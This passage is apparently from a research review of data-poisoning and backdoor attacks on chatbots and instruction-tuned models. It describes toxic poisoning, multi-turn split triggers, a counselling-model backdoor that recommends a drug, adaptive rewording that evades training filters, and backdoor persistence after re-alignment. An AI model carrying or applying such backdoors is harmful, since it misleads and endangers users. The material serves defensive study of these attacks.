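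The ranking on clean inputs depends on the dose. When a conversation has five toxic user turns and the model sees three turns of context, only the first toxic reply follows a friendly context. The other four follow a context that already contains an insult. An unpoisoned conversation supplies five friendly replies to friendly contexts. At an injection rate *q*, the share of friendly contexts that draw a toxic reply in the training data is therefore

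$$w = \frac{q}{q + 5(1-q)}$$

This is the mixture calculation from the beginning of the report, applied to the group of friendly contexts. It assumes that the attacker writes every user turn in the affected conversations and that the victim's turns are harmless. The next table compares the calculated values with the RTR measured on clean inputs when the poison comes from the toxic chatbot.

| Injection rate | Share in the training data | BlenderBot | BART |
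|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 1.14 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 2.66 | 3.42 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 5.60 | 12.22 |
| 30% | 7.9 | 7.60 | 21.98 |
| 40% | 11.8 | 8.70 | 35.40 |

In friendly conversations, BlenderBot gave toxic responses about as often as they appeared in its training data. The match is partly luck, because the toxicity classifier misses about a third of toxic text, so the true rates are probably 50% higher. BART was toxic less often than its training data at low injection rates, but nearly three times as often at higher ones. At an injection rate of 40%, its RTR was almost equal to that of the attackers' own chatbot, which was trained only on toxic text.

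BlenderBot learned from the poisoned data, but its toxic replies were largely confined to hostile conversations, while BART's also appeared in friendly ones. At injection rates of 5% or less, which are more realistic for an attacker, BlenderBot was if anything more toxic than BART on clean inputs, though both produced very few toxic replies.

The same reasoning explains why toxic inputs are much more dangerous. In the simulated data, nobody answers an insult politely, so nearly every reply to a hostile context is another insult, whatever the injection rate. With 1% of conversations poisoned, BART's RTR on toxic inputs was already 9.58% to 13.78%, depending on the source of the poison, compared with 0.64% with no poison. Real users would sometimes respond calmly to abuse, especially in an open forum where several people talk to the bot at once, and those replies would dilute the attack. The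 results on toxic inputs may therefore be worse with simulated users than they would be in practice.

### The backdoor

An attacker has to send the trigger and the toxic text in separate messages, because each training pair separates the context from the response and the chatbot speaks in between. The attacker's program first sends a harmless message containing the trigger, a single word. After the chatbot answers, the program sends a toxic message. When the developer splits the conversation into training pairs, the trigger is in the context and the toxic message is the response.

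The program made two of the five user turns toxic in each poisoned conversation, so an injection rate of 30% corresponds to a poisoning rate of about 12%, or 7,200 toxic replies. Weeks and colleagues compared poison from the toxic chatbot of the indiscriminate attack with poison from a copy that was trained on a smaller sample of 30,000 exchanges and repeats itself more. The table gives the RTR on inputs with the trigger.

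| Injection rate | BART, varied | BlenderBot, varied | BART, repetitive | BlenderBot, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 7.44 |
| 5% | 48.80 | 8.06 | 68.34 | 28.40 |
| 10% | 74.82 | 6.48 | 81.56 | 70.58 |
| 20% | 86.04 | 2.50 | 97.20 | 97.20 |
| 30% | 89.62 | 2.18 | 97.02 | 99.50 |

With varied insults at an injection rate of 30%, the backdoor worked in 89.62% of cases on BART and 2.18% on BlenderBot, the largest difference between the two chatbots in the experiment. With repetitive insults, the difference disappeared. At 10%, repetitive insults still seem to favour BlenderBot by 11 points, but the standard deviation between runs was about 15 points for both chatbots, so this gap may be due to chance.

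An attacker who wants varied insults has to spread the poisoned examples over many replies. BART lost only a few points when the insults varied, but BlenderBot learned almost nothing from them. BlenderBot did learn repetitive insults well, so it clearly had the capacity for a backdoor and could connect the trigger with a toxic reply two turns later. This helps defenders, because repeated messages are easier to find and delete. Weeks and colleagues point out that a developer could catch an attacker who used a single insult just by counting repeated messages.

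BlenderBot's figures for varied poison also fall as the injection rate rises, from 8.06% at a rate of 5% to 2.18% at 30%. A chatbot that resists poison should need more of it to show the same effect, but should not become safer as the amount increases. Something else in the training probably contributed to the decline, and none of the explanations discussed below accounts for the decline.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed these backdoors. At an injection rate of 30%, the RTR on inputs without the trigger stayed below 0.6% for BlenderBot and reached 3.28% for BART with varied poison. The quality scores did not reveal them either, as BART's GRADE score for coherence rose from about 0.83 without poison to 0.87 with it.

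Weeks and colleagues conclude that backdoors are harder to plant in chatbots than in text classifiers, where earlier attacks reached a success rate of 99% at an injection rate of 10%. But researchers usually measure the injection rate for classifiers as a share of examples, and poisoning 10% of conversations in this experiment poisons only about 4% of the pairs. At 30% of conversations, or 12% of pairs, the repetitive poison did as well as the attacks on classifiers. Much of the apparent difficulty may come from this difference in measurement.

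### Did curated data protect BlenderBot?

Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot is resilient because it was trained on conversations chosen for empathy and similar traits. They list this resilience among the main findings of their paper, but in their conference slides they write only that such data "might be" the reason. The experiment cannot show whether it is, because the two chatbots differ in too many other ways.

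The training schedule is the easiest difference to quantify. BART trained on 8 pairs per update and BlenderBot on 128, so BART made 16 times as many updates on the poisoned data, about 45,000 against 2,800. BlenderBot's learning rate was seven times higher, which partly offsets this. With Adam-type optimisers, each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives an approximate limit on how far any weight can move. The limit is 0.045 for BART (45,000 × 0.000001) and 0.020 for BlenderBot (2,800 × 0.000007). BART could therefore move more than twice as far from its harmless starting point. This is only a rough guide, because Weeks and colleagues name the optimiser only for BART's original dialogue training, and the same movement can affect one network more than another.

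A lighter training schedule would explain the backdoor results well. Brief training may be enough for a model to learn one repetitive response to a trigger but not a wide range of insults. This explanation also fits the clean pretraining experiment in translation, where most of the apparent protection came from fewer updates on the poisoned data.

There is some evidence against this explanation. After retraining on clean conversations, BlenderBot had a perplexity of 1.79 on held-out conversations and BART had one of 2.71, so BlenderBot had learned its data at least as well in far fewer updates. But its data may have been easier to learn. BlenderBot's simulated users were copies of BlenderBot itself, because the larger version did not fit in memory, so training on the clean replies reinforced what it would have said anyway. BART's simulated users were a BlenderBot with about a billion parameters,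 so BART had to learn another model's style from the clean pairs while also learning from the poisoned ones.

This arrangement also makes the comparison less clear because the friendly replies in BART's training data came from a BlenderBot that had already learned empathy from the curated conversations. The curated data therefore indirectly influenced BART during the round of training that the experiment was meant to test.

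The clean test inputs also favour BlenderBot. They come from PersonaChat, and one of BlenderBot's fine-tuning datasets, ConvAI2, is an extension of PersonaChat. BlenderBot had therefore been trained on polite replies to similar messages, while BART had been trained on DailyDialog. A low RTR on PersonaChat does not guarantee that the curated data would protect BlenderBot in other kinds of friendly conversation.

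*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), which builds on the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot, reports that the model was pretrained on 1.5 billion examples from Reddit. Weeks and colleagues describe BART's training text as mostly clean. If familiarity with the poison makes it easier to learn, as the results on code generators suggest, BlenderBot should have been the easier target for insults modelled on Reddit. The curated data, or BlenderBot's greater size, may have outweighed this familiarity.

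A later experiment from the same laboratory avoids some of these problems. Cheruvu and colleagues fine-tuned BART, BlenderBot and LLaMA-2-Chat on PersonaChat conversations between people instead of simulated users, and took the toxic examples from existing datasets instead of generating them with a BART model. One training set had 12,000 offensive examples among 40,000 pairs. The other had 2,200 examples of subtler faults, such as agreeing with a toxic statement, among 22,000 pairs. The table gives the RTR on toxic contexts in per cent, first without poison and then with it.

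| | BART | BlenderBot | LLaMA-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language, 30% of pairs | 2.5 → 22.8 | 4.6 → 14.2 | 8.8 → 50.8 |
| Subtler faults, 10% of pairs | 10 → 79.8 | 13.1 → 69.9 | 13.1 → 59.6 |

BlenderBot again had a lower RTR than BART, by 8.6 points for offensive language and 9.9 for subtler faults. The earlier gap therefore cannot be due only to poison written by a BART or to BlenderBot talking to itself. But the advantage is modest, and an RTR of 69.9% does not show resilience. BlenderBot's familiarity with PersonaChat and the models' differences in size and pretraining remain possible explanations for the gap.

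Offensive poison affected LLaMA-2-Chat the most of the three models, even though it had much more safety training than BlenderBot. This is a reason for caution about the slides' broader conclusion that safety alignment can make chatbots resilient. However, LLaMA-2-Chat also differs from the other two in size, architecture and fine-tuning method, so its result does not show that safety training is useless.

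On clean contexts, all these chatbots had an RTR near zero, even with 30% of the pairs poisoned. The poisoned contexts in this experiment came from different datasets than the clean ones, so the models could distinguish them. In the simulated conversations, a fifth of the toxic replies followed friendly contexts, and the chatbots became toxic in friendly conversations too. The overlap between the poison and normal use may matter more here than the choice of chatbot.

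Measurements of unpoisoned chatbots also give mixed support to the idea that fine-tuning on curated data reduces toxicity. *Why So Toxic?* compared a small BlenderBot of 90 million parameters with TwitterBot, which has the same basic design and pretraining but more than 700 million parameters and was fine-tuned on Twitter. Given comments from Reddit's politics forum, BlenderBot gave toxic replies in 2.01% of cases and TwitterBot in 3.55%. Given comments from 4chan, BlenderBot had the higher rate, at 8.38% compared with 6.98% for TwitterBot. *Why So Toxic?* also tested harmless-looking messages generated to provoke toxic replies. These worked on the medium BlenderBot in 3.27% of cases, the large BlenderBot in 6.67% and DialoGPT in 8.27%. The large BlenderBot's rate was about twice the medium one's, although both had the same kind of curated fine-tuning.

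A cleaner test is feasible with small models. It would fine-tune one copy each of BART-base and BlenderBot's Reddit-pretrained network on DailyDialog, and another copy of each on the curated conversations. All four chatbots would then train on the same poisoned conversations, with poison and friendly replies generated by models unrelated to either network. If curated data gives protection, both networks should be more resistant after the curated fine-tuning. If the resistance comes from size or pretraining, BlenderBot's network should do better with either dataset. Repeating everything with batch sizes of 8 and 128 would isolate the effect of the training schedule. With five runs for each of the eight conditions, the test would take 40 training runs. The test inputs should include friendly conversations from outside both fine-tuning datasets.

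### Filters, and an attacker who prepares for them

Weeks and colleagues tested three existing defences, all of which rely on a toxicity classifier. These defences were designed for chatbots that pick up toxicity by accident.

A training-time filter uses a classifier to flag toxic context-response pairs and deletes them before the chatbot trains on the data. Weeks and colleagues tried this with their own classifier and with Perspective, a moderation service from Google. At the recommended threshold, Perspective caught only 17.3% of the toxic pairs, so they used a stricter threshold.

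A multi-level filter does the same and also screens the chatbot's output. The chatbot generates 20 candidate replies, and the classifier removes the toxic ones. If it removes all 20, the user gets the least toxic one. Both filters follow *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*.

Attribute conditioning (ATCON) keeps the toxic pairs in the training data and starts each context with a marker for whether the classifier labeled the response toxic or clean. When the chatbot is in use, the developer always supplies the clean marker, so that it produces responses like the clean ones it was trained on.

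An adaptive attacker knows about these defences. In the experiment, the attacker had no access to the developer's classifier and reworded toxic messages until a publicly available one no longer flagged them. The table gives the RTR at an injection rate of 30%, first for the ordinary attack and then for the adaptive one. The figures for toxic inputs are from the indiscriminate attack, and those for triggered inputs are from the backdoor with repetitive poison.

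| Defence | BART, toxic inputs | BlenderBot, toxic inputs | BART, triggered | BlenderBot, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.52 → 56.80 | 40.06 → 33.78 | 97.02 → 96.38 | 99.50 → 96.86 |
| Training-time filter | 5.86 → 36.72 | 2.22 → 15.84 | 0.02 → 20.28 | 0.02 → 2.78 |
| The same, with Perspective | 10.86 → 31.00 | 10.80 → 13.14 | 0.00 → 9.00 | 0.04 → 2.40 |
| Multi-level filter | 5.42 → 18.24 | 1.02 → 13.68 | 0.00 → 0.08 | 0.00 → 0.16 |
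| Attribute conditioning | 6.62 → 33.52 | 2.06 → 16.44 | 0.00 → 13.32 | 0.04 → 3.34 |

Against the ordinary attack, every defence stopped the backdoor almost completely but left some toxicity in the indiscriminate case. Weeks and colleagues' classifier caught about 97% of the poison aimed at BART. That leaves roughly 600 of the 18,000 toxic replies in the indiscriminate attack and about 240 of the 7,200 in the backdoor attack, the same numbers as at an injection rate of 1%. At that rate, the indiscriminate attack still produced an RTR of 9.58% on toxic inputs, while the backdoor barely worked. A filter of this kind therefore shrinks an attack by a factor of about 30, which leaves too little poison for a backdoor to take hold.

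These results probably overstate how well the defences work. The attackers used a classifier to select their most toxic messages, and the same classifier then filtered the training data and counted toxic replies in the evaluation. Toxic text that it does not recognise would pass the filter and also go uncounted. When toxicity was measured with Perspective, which is a more independent test, the RTR on toxic inputs was about 11% for both chatbots, so BlenderBot no longer had an advantage.

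In another test, Weeks and colleagues trained a filter only on insults, leaving out threats and other kinds of abuse. The share of poison it caught fell from 96.67% to 70.05% for BART and from 95.76% to 59.76% for BlenderBot. A developer who does not know what kind of abuse to expect could end up with a similarly incomplete filter, even when the attacker makes no effort to hide.

The adaptive attacker did much more damage. With the training-time filter in place, rewording raised BART's RTR on toxic inputs from 5.86% to 36.72%, and attribute conditioning did little better. The multi-level filter was the most effective defence, because a chatbot that has learned disguised insults sometimes produces them undisguised, and the output check can catch those. When the poison was varied, which makes it harder for a developer to spot by its repetition, BART's backdoor still worked in 13.38% of cases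 with the multi-level filter and in 46.56% with the training-time filter alone. Weeks and colleagues retrained their scoring classifier to recognise reworded abuse before measuring these rates, so small differences between the ordinary and adaptive figures may be due to the change of classifier.

BlenderBot's low rates under the adaptive backdoor are due to the developer's filter rather than a sturdier model. Only 16.5% of the reworded messages aimed at BlenderBot got past the filter's classifier, so most of the poison never reached the model. Without a filter, the same poison gave an RTR of 96.86%.

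## Backdoors spread over several turns of a conversation

Weeks and colleagues planted a one-word trigger in a single message. Because a chatbot's input is the whole conversation history, an attacker can also split a trigger across turns, with one part in an early message and another several turns later. The target response then appears only once the history contains every part.

### What the conversation format adds

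Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, describe this formally. Write $x_i$ for the user's message in turn *i* and $y_i$ for the chatbot's reply to it. Before replying in turn *i*, the chatbot receives the history $h_i = (x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}, y_{i-1}, x_i)$. If $\mathcal{D}_{x_1}$ is the set of possible first messages, and so on for the rest, the possible histories form a product space:

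$$\mathcal{D}_{h_i} = \mathcal{D}_{x_1} \times \mathcal{D}_{y_1} \times \cdots \times \mathcal{D}_{x_i}$$

The product contains every way of choosing one element from each set, so it grows quickly with the number of turns. Ten possible messages in each of three turns give 1,000 sequences of user messages. An attacker can use only one of these sets against a system that answers single requests. In a conversation, the attacker can alter the current message and any selection of earlier ones, and leave the rest unchanged.

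Suppose someone wants a cooking chatbot to answer in rhyme when a user mentions a lighthouse and later asks about soup. In the poisoned conversations, the user mentions a lighthouse in one message, the conversation continues normally, and the user finally asks about soup and the chatbot replies with a rhyming recipe. A user who only mentions a lighthouse, or only asks about soup, should get an ordinary answer.

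Splitting the trigger lets an attacker build a rare trigger out of common words. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 training conversations are poisoned, and each of the two trigger words occurs in 1% of the clean ones. If "soup" alone is the trigger, about 990 clean conversations also contain it, so only about half of the conversations with that word carry the attacker's response. If both words are required and they occur independently, only about 10 clean conversations contain the trigger, and about 99% of the conversations with it carry the attacker's response. The advantage would be smaller for words from related topics, which tend to occur together.

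The model also has to learn that one part of the trigger is not enough. In the training data, a rhyme follows half of all soup questions, so a model that responds only to the soup part may start rhyming for anyone who asks about soup. Attackers therefore add conversations that pair one part of the trigger with an ordinary reply, which increases the number of conversations they have to insert.

Defenders need to run more tests when a backdoor's trigger is spread over several turns. Checking 100 candidate topics one at a time takes 100 test conversations, but checking every ordered pair of different topics takes 9,900.

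### One trigger repeated in every message

*Multi-Turn Hidden Backdoor in Large Language Model-powered Chatbot Models* (Chen, Ivanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler way to spread a trigger over a conversation. The team, which is not the one behind the translation experiments, attacked four small decoder-only models: DialoGPT (347 million parameters), OPT (350 million), a LLaMA (160 million) and GPT-Neo (125 million). They trained each model for three epochs (passes over the data) on DailyDialog, the same 13,118 conversations that Weeks and colleagues used to build their BART chatbot. A poisoning rate of 2% means about 260 poisoned conversations.

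The trigger was an everyday interjection or punctuation mark, and the target was a fixed sentence. In the single-turn attack, one message in each poisoned conversation contained the trigger, and the fixed sentence came next. In the multi-turn attack, every user message contained the same trigger, and the fixed sentence came at the end. The multi-turn trigger is therefore closer to one repeated signal than to a trigger split into parts. The table gives the mean ASR on DialoGPT over six triggers at a 2% poisoning rate, with the range in brackets.

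| Trigger | Single-turn attack | Multi-turn attack |
|---|---|---|
| Interjections | 97.4% (92.0–99.6) | 99.5% (98.6–100) |
| Punctuation marks | 83.0% (57.5–96.6) | 99.0% (97.6–99.8) |

The poisoned models' average perplexity stayed within 0.05 of the clean model's 4.07, so measuring fluency would not have exposed the attack. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the single-turn attack was much weaker, and repeating the trigger nearly doubled the ASR, averaged over 20 triggers.

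Some of this improvement may come from the scoring. Chen and colleagues count a test conversation as a success if any of the chatbot's replies contains the fixed sentence, so a conversation with five triggered messages gives the attack five chances. The weakest punctuation mark had a single-turn ASR of 57.5%. If each of five messages worked independently at that rate, at least one would work in 1 − 0.425⁵, or 98.6%, of conversations. Its measured multi-turn ASR was 99.8%. Replies within a conversation are not independent, so the extra chances probably contributed less than this calculation suggests, but scoring only the final reply would have ruled out this explanation.

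At poisoning rates of 1% to 3%, the single-turn attack worked best when the triggered message was near the start or the end of the poisoned conversations. In another experiment, only the first one or two user messages of each poisoned conversation contained the trigger, so it was seven or five sentences away from the fixed sentence. The ASR was still about 60% and 70%, respectively, when the test conversations had the trigger in every message. DialoGPT can evidently learn a connection across several ordinary turns. Chen and colleagues did not train a recurrent network, so the experiment cannot show whether transformers learn such connections better.

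Chen and colleagues designed the multi-turn attack partly to cope with system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer puts at the start of every conversation. An earlier single-turn backdoor in GPT-2 had a low ASR when a system prompt was present and often fired without its trigger. But that trigger was a very common punctuation mark, so the system prompt may well have contained it. Chen and colleagues tested the multi-turn attack using the first sentence of each test conversation as the system prompt. Deployed chatbots usually have much longer and more directive system prompts, so the attack may be less robust in practice.

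They also list the number of training epochs among the factors that affect the attack, but they give results only for three epochs. The translation and BlenderBot experiments suggest that the number of epochs could matter a great deal.

An earlier attack on translation models worked very well with trigger sentences written by a language model, using a different sentence in each poisoned example. On DialoGPT, this kind of trigger had an ASR of 0% at a 2% poisoning rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that transformers blur the difference between such sentences and normal ones, but this is hard to reconcile with how easily transformers learned other backdoors in translation. The attack may instead have failed because 260 examples with no word in common are too few to teach a model to recognise a style.

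### Why the four models look alike

Chen and colleagues compared GPT-Neo, OPT and LLaMA models, using a single punctuation mark as the trigger. They report an attack success rate of at least 96% for all four models at a poisoning rate of 2%, but plot the results without listing a number for each model. In the text, they say the attack reached 96% at a poisoning rate of 1%.

At 2%, the models can differ by at most four points, and a gap of that size means little, since changing the punctuation mark moved the single-turn ASR by 39 points on DialoGPT alone. ASRs near 100% can also hide real differences between models. If one model needed 80 poisoned conversations to learn the backdoor and another needed 200, both would look equally vulnerable with 260.

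Comparing the four models at lower poisoning rates would be more informative. When Chen and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.5%, or about 66 conversations, the best ASR was only 25%. Most of the learning therefore happens between roughly 66 and 260 poisoned conversations, but they did not compare the four models below a rate of 1%.

Two studies from 2026 report attack success rates (ASR) so close to 100% on most models that they leave little room for comparison. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, put the trigger in the chatbot's earlier reply, which Hao and colleagues had assumed the attacker would not alter. At poisoning rates of 5% to 20%, the ASR was about 94% or higher for Llama-2, Mistral and Gemma, and between 84% and 96% for DeepSeek-R1. Zhang and colleagues count only the conversations in which the trigger appeared, sometimes just a few dozen, so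 the lower figures are weak evidence that DeepSeek-R1 is more resistant. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, used the turn number as the trigger and reached an ASR of 96% to 99% on four model families, but they tampered with the training code rather than the data.

### Two counselling models below the ceiling

Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, give results for five doses, which makes differences between models visible. They fine-tuned Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2 (7 billion) with the same training settings on two Chinese collections of counselling dialogues. In their scenario, two people who contribute dialogues work together to control both sides of the conversation, one as the client and the other as the counsellor.

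The trigger was an ordinary expression of distress. In the simplest version of the attack, the model had to recommend a particular antidepressant in its next reply. The table gives the ASR in per cent on 134 test conversations.

| Poisoned dialogues | Llama 3, PsyDT | Qwen2, PsyDT | Llama 3, PsyDial | Qwen2, PsyDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.4 | 15.7 | 19.4 | 8.2 |
| 200 | 44.0 | 55.2 | 68.7 | 60.5 |
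| 300 | 57.5 | 81.3 | 74.6 | 69.4 |
| 400 | 79.9 | 87.3 | 84.3 | 78.4 |
| 500 | 84.3 | 91.8 | 85.1 | 82.1 |

On PsyDT, Qwen2 was more vulnerable than Llama 3 at every dose except the lowest, where they were about equal. On PsyDial, Llama 3 was more vulnerable at every dose. An experiment on only one of these datasets would have given a clear ranking that the other dataset contradicts.

The largest gap is 24 points, on PsyDT at 300 poisoned dialogues, and it shrinks to 7 points at 500. Interpolating between the reported doses gives an estimated dose for 50% ASR of about 245 dialogues for Llama 3 and 185 for Qwen2 on PsyDT, and about 160 and 180 on PsyDial. For Llama 3, this dose therefore differed more between the datasets than it did between the models on either dataset. Xia and colleagues give one figure per setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

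The reported poisoning rate of less than 0.6% for 500 poisoned dialogues is the number of poisoned replies, one per dialogue, divided by the number of turns in the whole collection. As a share of dialogues, the poison makes up nearly a tenth of the PsyDT training set and about a sixth of the PsyDial one. Repeating the attack would require getting all 500 dialogues accepted.

Xia and colleagues also spread the target behaviour over three replies, in which the model first comforts the client, then brings up treatment, and finally names a drug. With 500 poisoned dialogues, the first step succeeded in 92% to 98% of cases, but the complete sequence succeeded in only 57% to 66%. Some loss is unavoidable when every step has to work. For example, three independent steps that each succeed 85% of the time would all succeed in 61% of conversations. GPT-4o helped write the poisoned dialogues and judged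 whether the sequence was complete, so its judgements may favour replies in its own style.

### Two topics as the trigger

Hao and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Vicuna (7 billion), to test a trigger made of two topics that appear in different user messages. In one setting, both topics were harmful, and the poisoned model was supposed to refuse the question on the first topic but give a harmful answer once the second came up. In the other setting, the first topic was harmless.

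The fine-tuning data contained 2,000 poisoned conversations, about 8% of the total. It also contained 10,000 helpful conversations, 10,000 in which the chatbot refused various harmful requests, and at least 2,000 in which only one of the trigger's harmful topics came up and the chatbot refused. This last group teaches the model not to activate the backdoor in response to one topic alone.

Hao and colleagues then re-aligned each poisoned model by fine-tuning it on another 10,000 helpful and 10,000 harmless conversations. The table gives the ASR in per cent for the clean, poisoned and re-aligned models, in that order.

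| Trigger | 1.1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two harmful topics | 18 → 76 → 65 | 12 → 94 → 72 |
| A harmless topic, then a harmful one | 8 → 86 → 69 | 3 → 93 → 71 |
| The same two topics in one message | 22 → 80 → 76 | 18 → 81 → 74 |
| A single harmful topic | 4 → 78 → 10 | not tested |

The third row comes from a separate experiment with instruction-tuned models of the same two sizes, which answer one request at a time. Unpoisoned models sometimes answer harmful questions too, so the clean figures are above zero.

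A normal safety test would have missed the split triggers. When only one of the trigger topics came up, the poisoned chat models still refused 88% to 96% of harmful questions. Their answers to harmless questions were also almost as good as before. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answers 8.96 out of 10 before the two-topic poisoning and 8.68 afterwards.

The attacker in this scenario fine-tunes the model and publishes it, so they control both the clean and the poisoned conversations. However, a developer who mixes ordinary helpful and harmless conversations into a poisoned dataset would unknowingly supply much of the same clean data.

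### Why re-alignment left most of the backdoor in place

Re-alignment lowered the ASR of the split triggers in the chat models by 11 to 22 percentage points, but it did not fall below 65% in any of them. Hao and colleagues attribute the limited effect to the poisoned models' training data, which already included helpful and harmless conversations like those in the re-alignment set. The loss on that set was therefore low from the start, so fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly.

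The loss function shows why this would happen. Before a model turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities, each token has a raw score *s*. If the correct token currently has probability *p*, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial s} = -(1 - p)$$

A refusal token that already has a probability of 0.95 produces a slope of size 0.05. At a probability of 0.05, the size would be 0.95, or 19 times as large. Examples that the model already handles well therefore have little effect on its weights.

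Average loss alone does not explain how well re-alignment removed the backdoors. Whether the clean data happened to activate a backdoor seems to have mattered most. Re-alignment reduced the single-topic backdoor's ASR from 78% to 10%, close to the clean model's 4%. The re-alignment data contained refusals on that topic, where the poisoned model would have given harmful answers, so the loss on those examples was high and training corrected the model's answers. A model with a split trigger already refuses questions about either topic alone. Only a conversation that combines both topics would expose the fault, and the re-alignment data presumably contained few or no such conversations.

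Hao and colleagues also tested 16 combinations of dataset sizes, using TinyLlama and two harmful topics. Each poisoned dataset contained 2,000 poisoned conversations and between 10,000 and 40,000 ordinary helpful and harmless ones. The re-alignment sets also ranged from 10,000 to 40,000 conversations. More re-alignment data generally weakened the backdoor, but the ASR stayed above 50% even when they trained the model on the smallest poisoned dataset and then re-aligned it with the largest re-alignment set.

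Adding more ordinary data to the poisoned dataset generally made the backdoor more persistent, even though it lowered the poisoning rate from 14% to less than 5%. This suggests that the poisoning rate alone does not determine a backdoor's strength. The result fits the low-loss explanation, because a model that has seen more ordinary conversations has less left to learn from the re-alignment set.

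Hao and colleagues also re-aligned TinyLlama on the same amount of data from a different public collection. The unfamiliar conversations should have produced a higher initial loss and larger changes to the weights. The ASR fell slightly further but stayed above 50% for both pairs of topics. They do not report the initial losses or the size of the weight changes, so these experiments support their explanation only indirectly.

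### Are larger chat models more vulnerable?

Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models memorise a backdoor more easily and keep it for longer, and they expect the problem to get worse as chat models grow. Their evidence that larger models memorise a backdoor more easily is weak, and their results suggest that larger models lose it sooner.

With two harmful topics, Vicuna's ASR after poisoning was 18 points higher than TinyLlama's. Each figure comes from 100 test conversations, and the choice of conversations alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The 7-point gap with a harmless first topic could be chance, as could the gaps of 7 and 2 points after re-alignment.

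Re-alignment also reduced Vicuna's ASR more than TinyLlama's, by 22 points in both settings compared with 11 and 17. Vicuna's ASR may have fallen further only because it started higher, but the results show no sign that larger models retain backdoors better.

Besides size, the two models differ in their pretraining and chat training. Hao and colleagues also used batches of 256 conversations for TinyLlama and 128 for Vicuna. With the same learning rate and number of epochs, TinyLlama received about 375 updates on the poisoned data and Vicuna about 750. The additional updates could explain part of Vicuna's higher ASR, just as the training schedule may explain part of the difference between BART and BlenderBot.

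In the experiment with both topics in one message, the two models were trained with the same batch size, learning rate and number of epochs, and their ASRs were 80% and 81%. However, this experiment used different data and starting models from the one with the chat models, and it tested only the harmless-harmful pair of topics, where the gap between the chat models was already small. So it does not show that batch size caused the gap, but it does not support an effect of model size either.

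In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2024), Mistral-7B learned a split trigger at a poisoning rate of 5%, while Llama-3-8B needed about 20%. Tong, Xu and colleagues suggest that smaller models, rather than larger ones, pick up backdoors more easily, but these two models are nearly the same size, so a difference in pretraining is at least as likely an explanation.

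## Model size, model family and the number of poisoned examples

TinyLlama and Vicuna differ in pretraining as well as size, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of size. Developers often release one design in several sizes, and comparing those models is a fairer test.

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) instruction-tuned versions of T5, an encoder-decoder model, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They trained each version on a public collection of tasks mixed with a small number of poisoned examples, often about 100. The effect of model size differed between the two attacks they tried.

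### Why two attacks on T5 gave different size trends

The polarity attack is meant to make the model classify any text that mentions a chosen name as positive, however negative the text is. The training data came from ten datasets on sentiment and toxic language, with about 500 examples each, so 100 poisoned examples made up about 2% of the data. Wan and colleagues put the poisoned examples in five of the datasets and tested the models on 13 other classification tasks, using negative texts that mentioned the name.

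With 100 negative texts falsely labelled as positive, the 3-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 92.8%, more than double that of the 770-million-parameter model. The ASR of the 11-billion-parameter model could not be much higher, but the larger models also needed fewer epochs to reach the same ASR. The trend was similar when every poisoned example had a correct label, which makes the poison much harder for a human reviewer to spot. The ASR was then 55.6%, but only 24.8% on the smallest model.

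The output-degrading attack is meant to ruin the model's answer to any request that contains the trigger. In the strongest version, each poisoned example had the trigger phrase as its entire answer. Wan and colleagues trained on 756 tasks and tested on 119 new ones. On triggered inputs, the average score fell by 36.9 points for the smallest model and by 25.0 points for the largest. An unpoisoned model also lost about 8 points, because inserting a new name into a text can make the reference answer wrong.

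The two attacks require different things of the model, which may explain the opposite trends. The polarity attack works only if the model learns from five datasets to treat the name as a positive sign, then applies this to tasks it has never seen. Wan and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at carrying poisoned information from one task to another. The output-degrading attack does not depend on this transfer, because any bad answer lowers the score. The poisoned models' answers averaged two characters, compared with 27 for an unpoisoned model, and many did not repeat the trigger phrase. A small model can fail in this way as easily as a large one. The largest model may also have been better at recognising that the new tasks were unlike the poisoned ones, though this is speculation.

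The results also varied between training runs. When the poison covered 18 tasks, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points, but with 36 tasks it stayed between 42.9 and 46.0. A 12-point difference between model sizes could therefore be due to chance with 18 tasks but a real effect with 36.

### What it costs to train a model less

If stronger models learn the polarity attack more easily, a developer might protect a model by limiting how much it learns. Wan and colleagues tested this on the 3-billion-parameter model with 100 mislabelled examples.

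| Change to the training | ASR | Loss of validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ten epochs) | 92.8% | – |
| Two epochs | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| A tenth of the learning rate | 29.9% | 8.0% |
| Deleting the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss | 35.2% | 3.0% |

Early stopping works because the model learns the ordinary patterns in the data before it learns the poison, as the sentiment classifier of Wallace and colleagues did. It gave a lower ASR than reducing the learning rate and reduced accuracy less. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates, the rough guide used above for BART and BlenderBot, would have predicted a lower ASR for the reduced learning rate, so that guide is only a loose one. Choosing the 770-million-parameter model would also have cut the ASR by more than half, but that model is weaker.

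Wan and colleagues removed half of the poison by deleting examples that had a high loss after two epochs. Mislabelled examples have a high loss because they contradict what the model has learned from the rest of the data, so it gives their labels a low probability. The timing matters because after six epochs the model had learned the poison too, and removing half of it would have meant deleting 53.2% of the training set. Using a model that had not been fine-tuned would have meant deleting 22.4%.

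If the data contains no poison, all of these measures cost accuracy for no benefit.

### Twenty-four models from eight series

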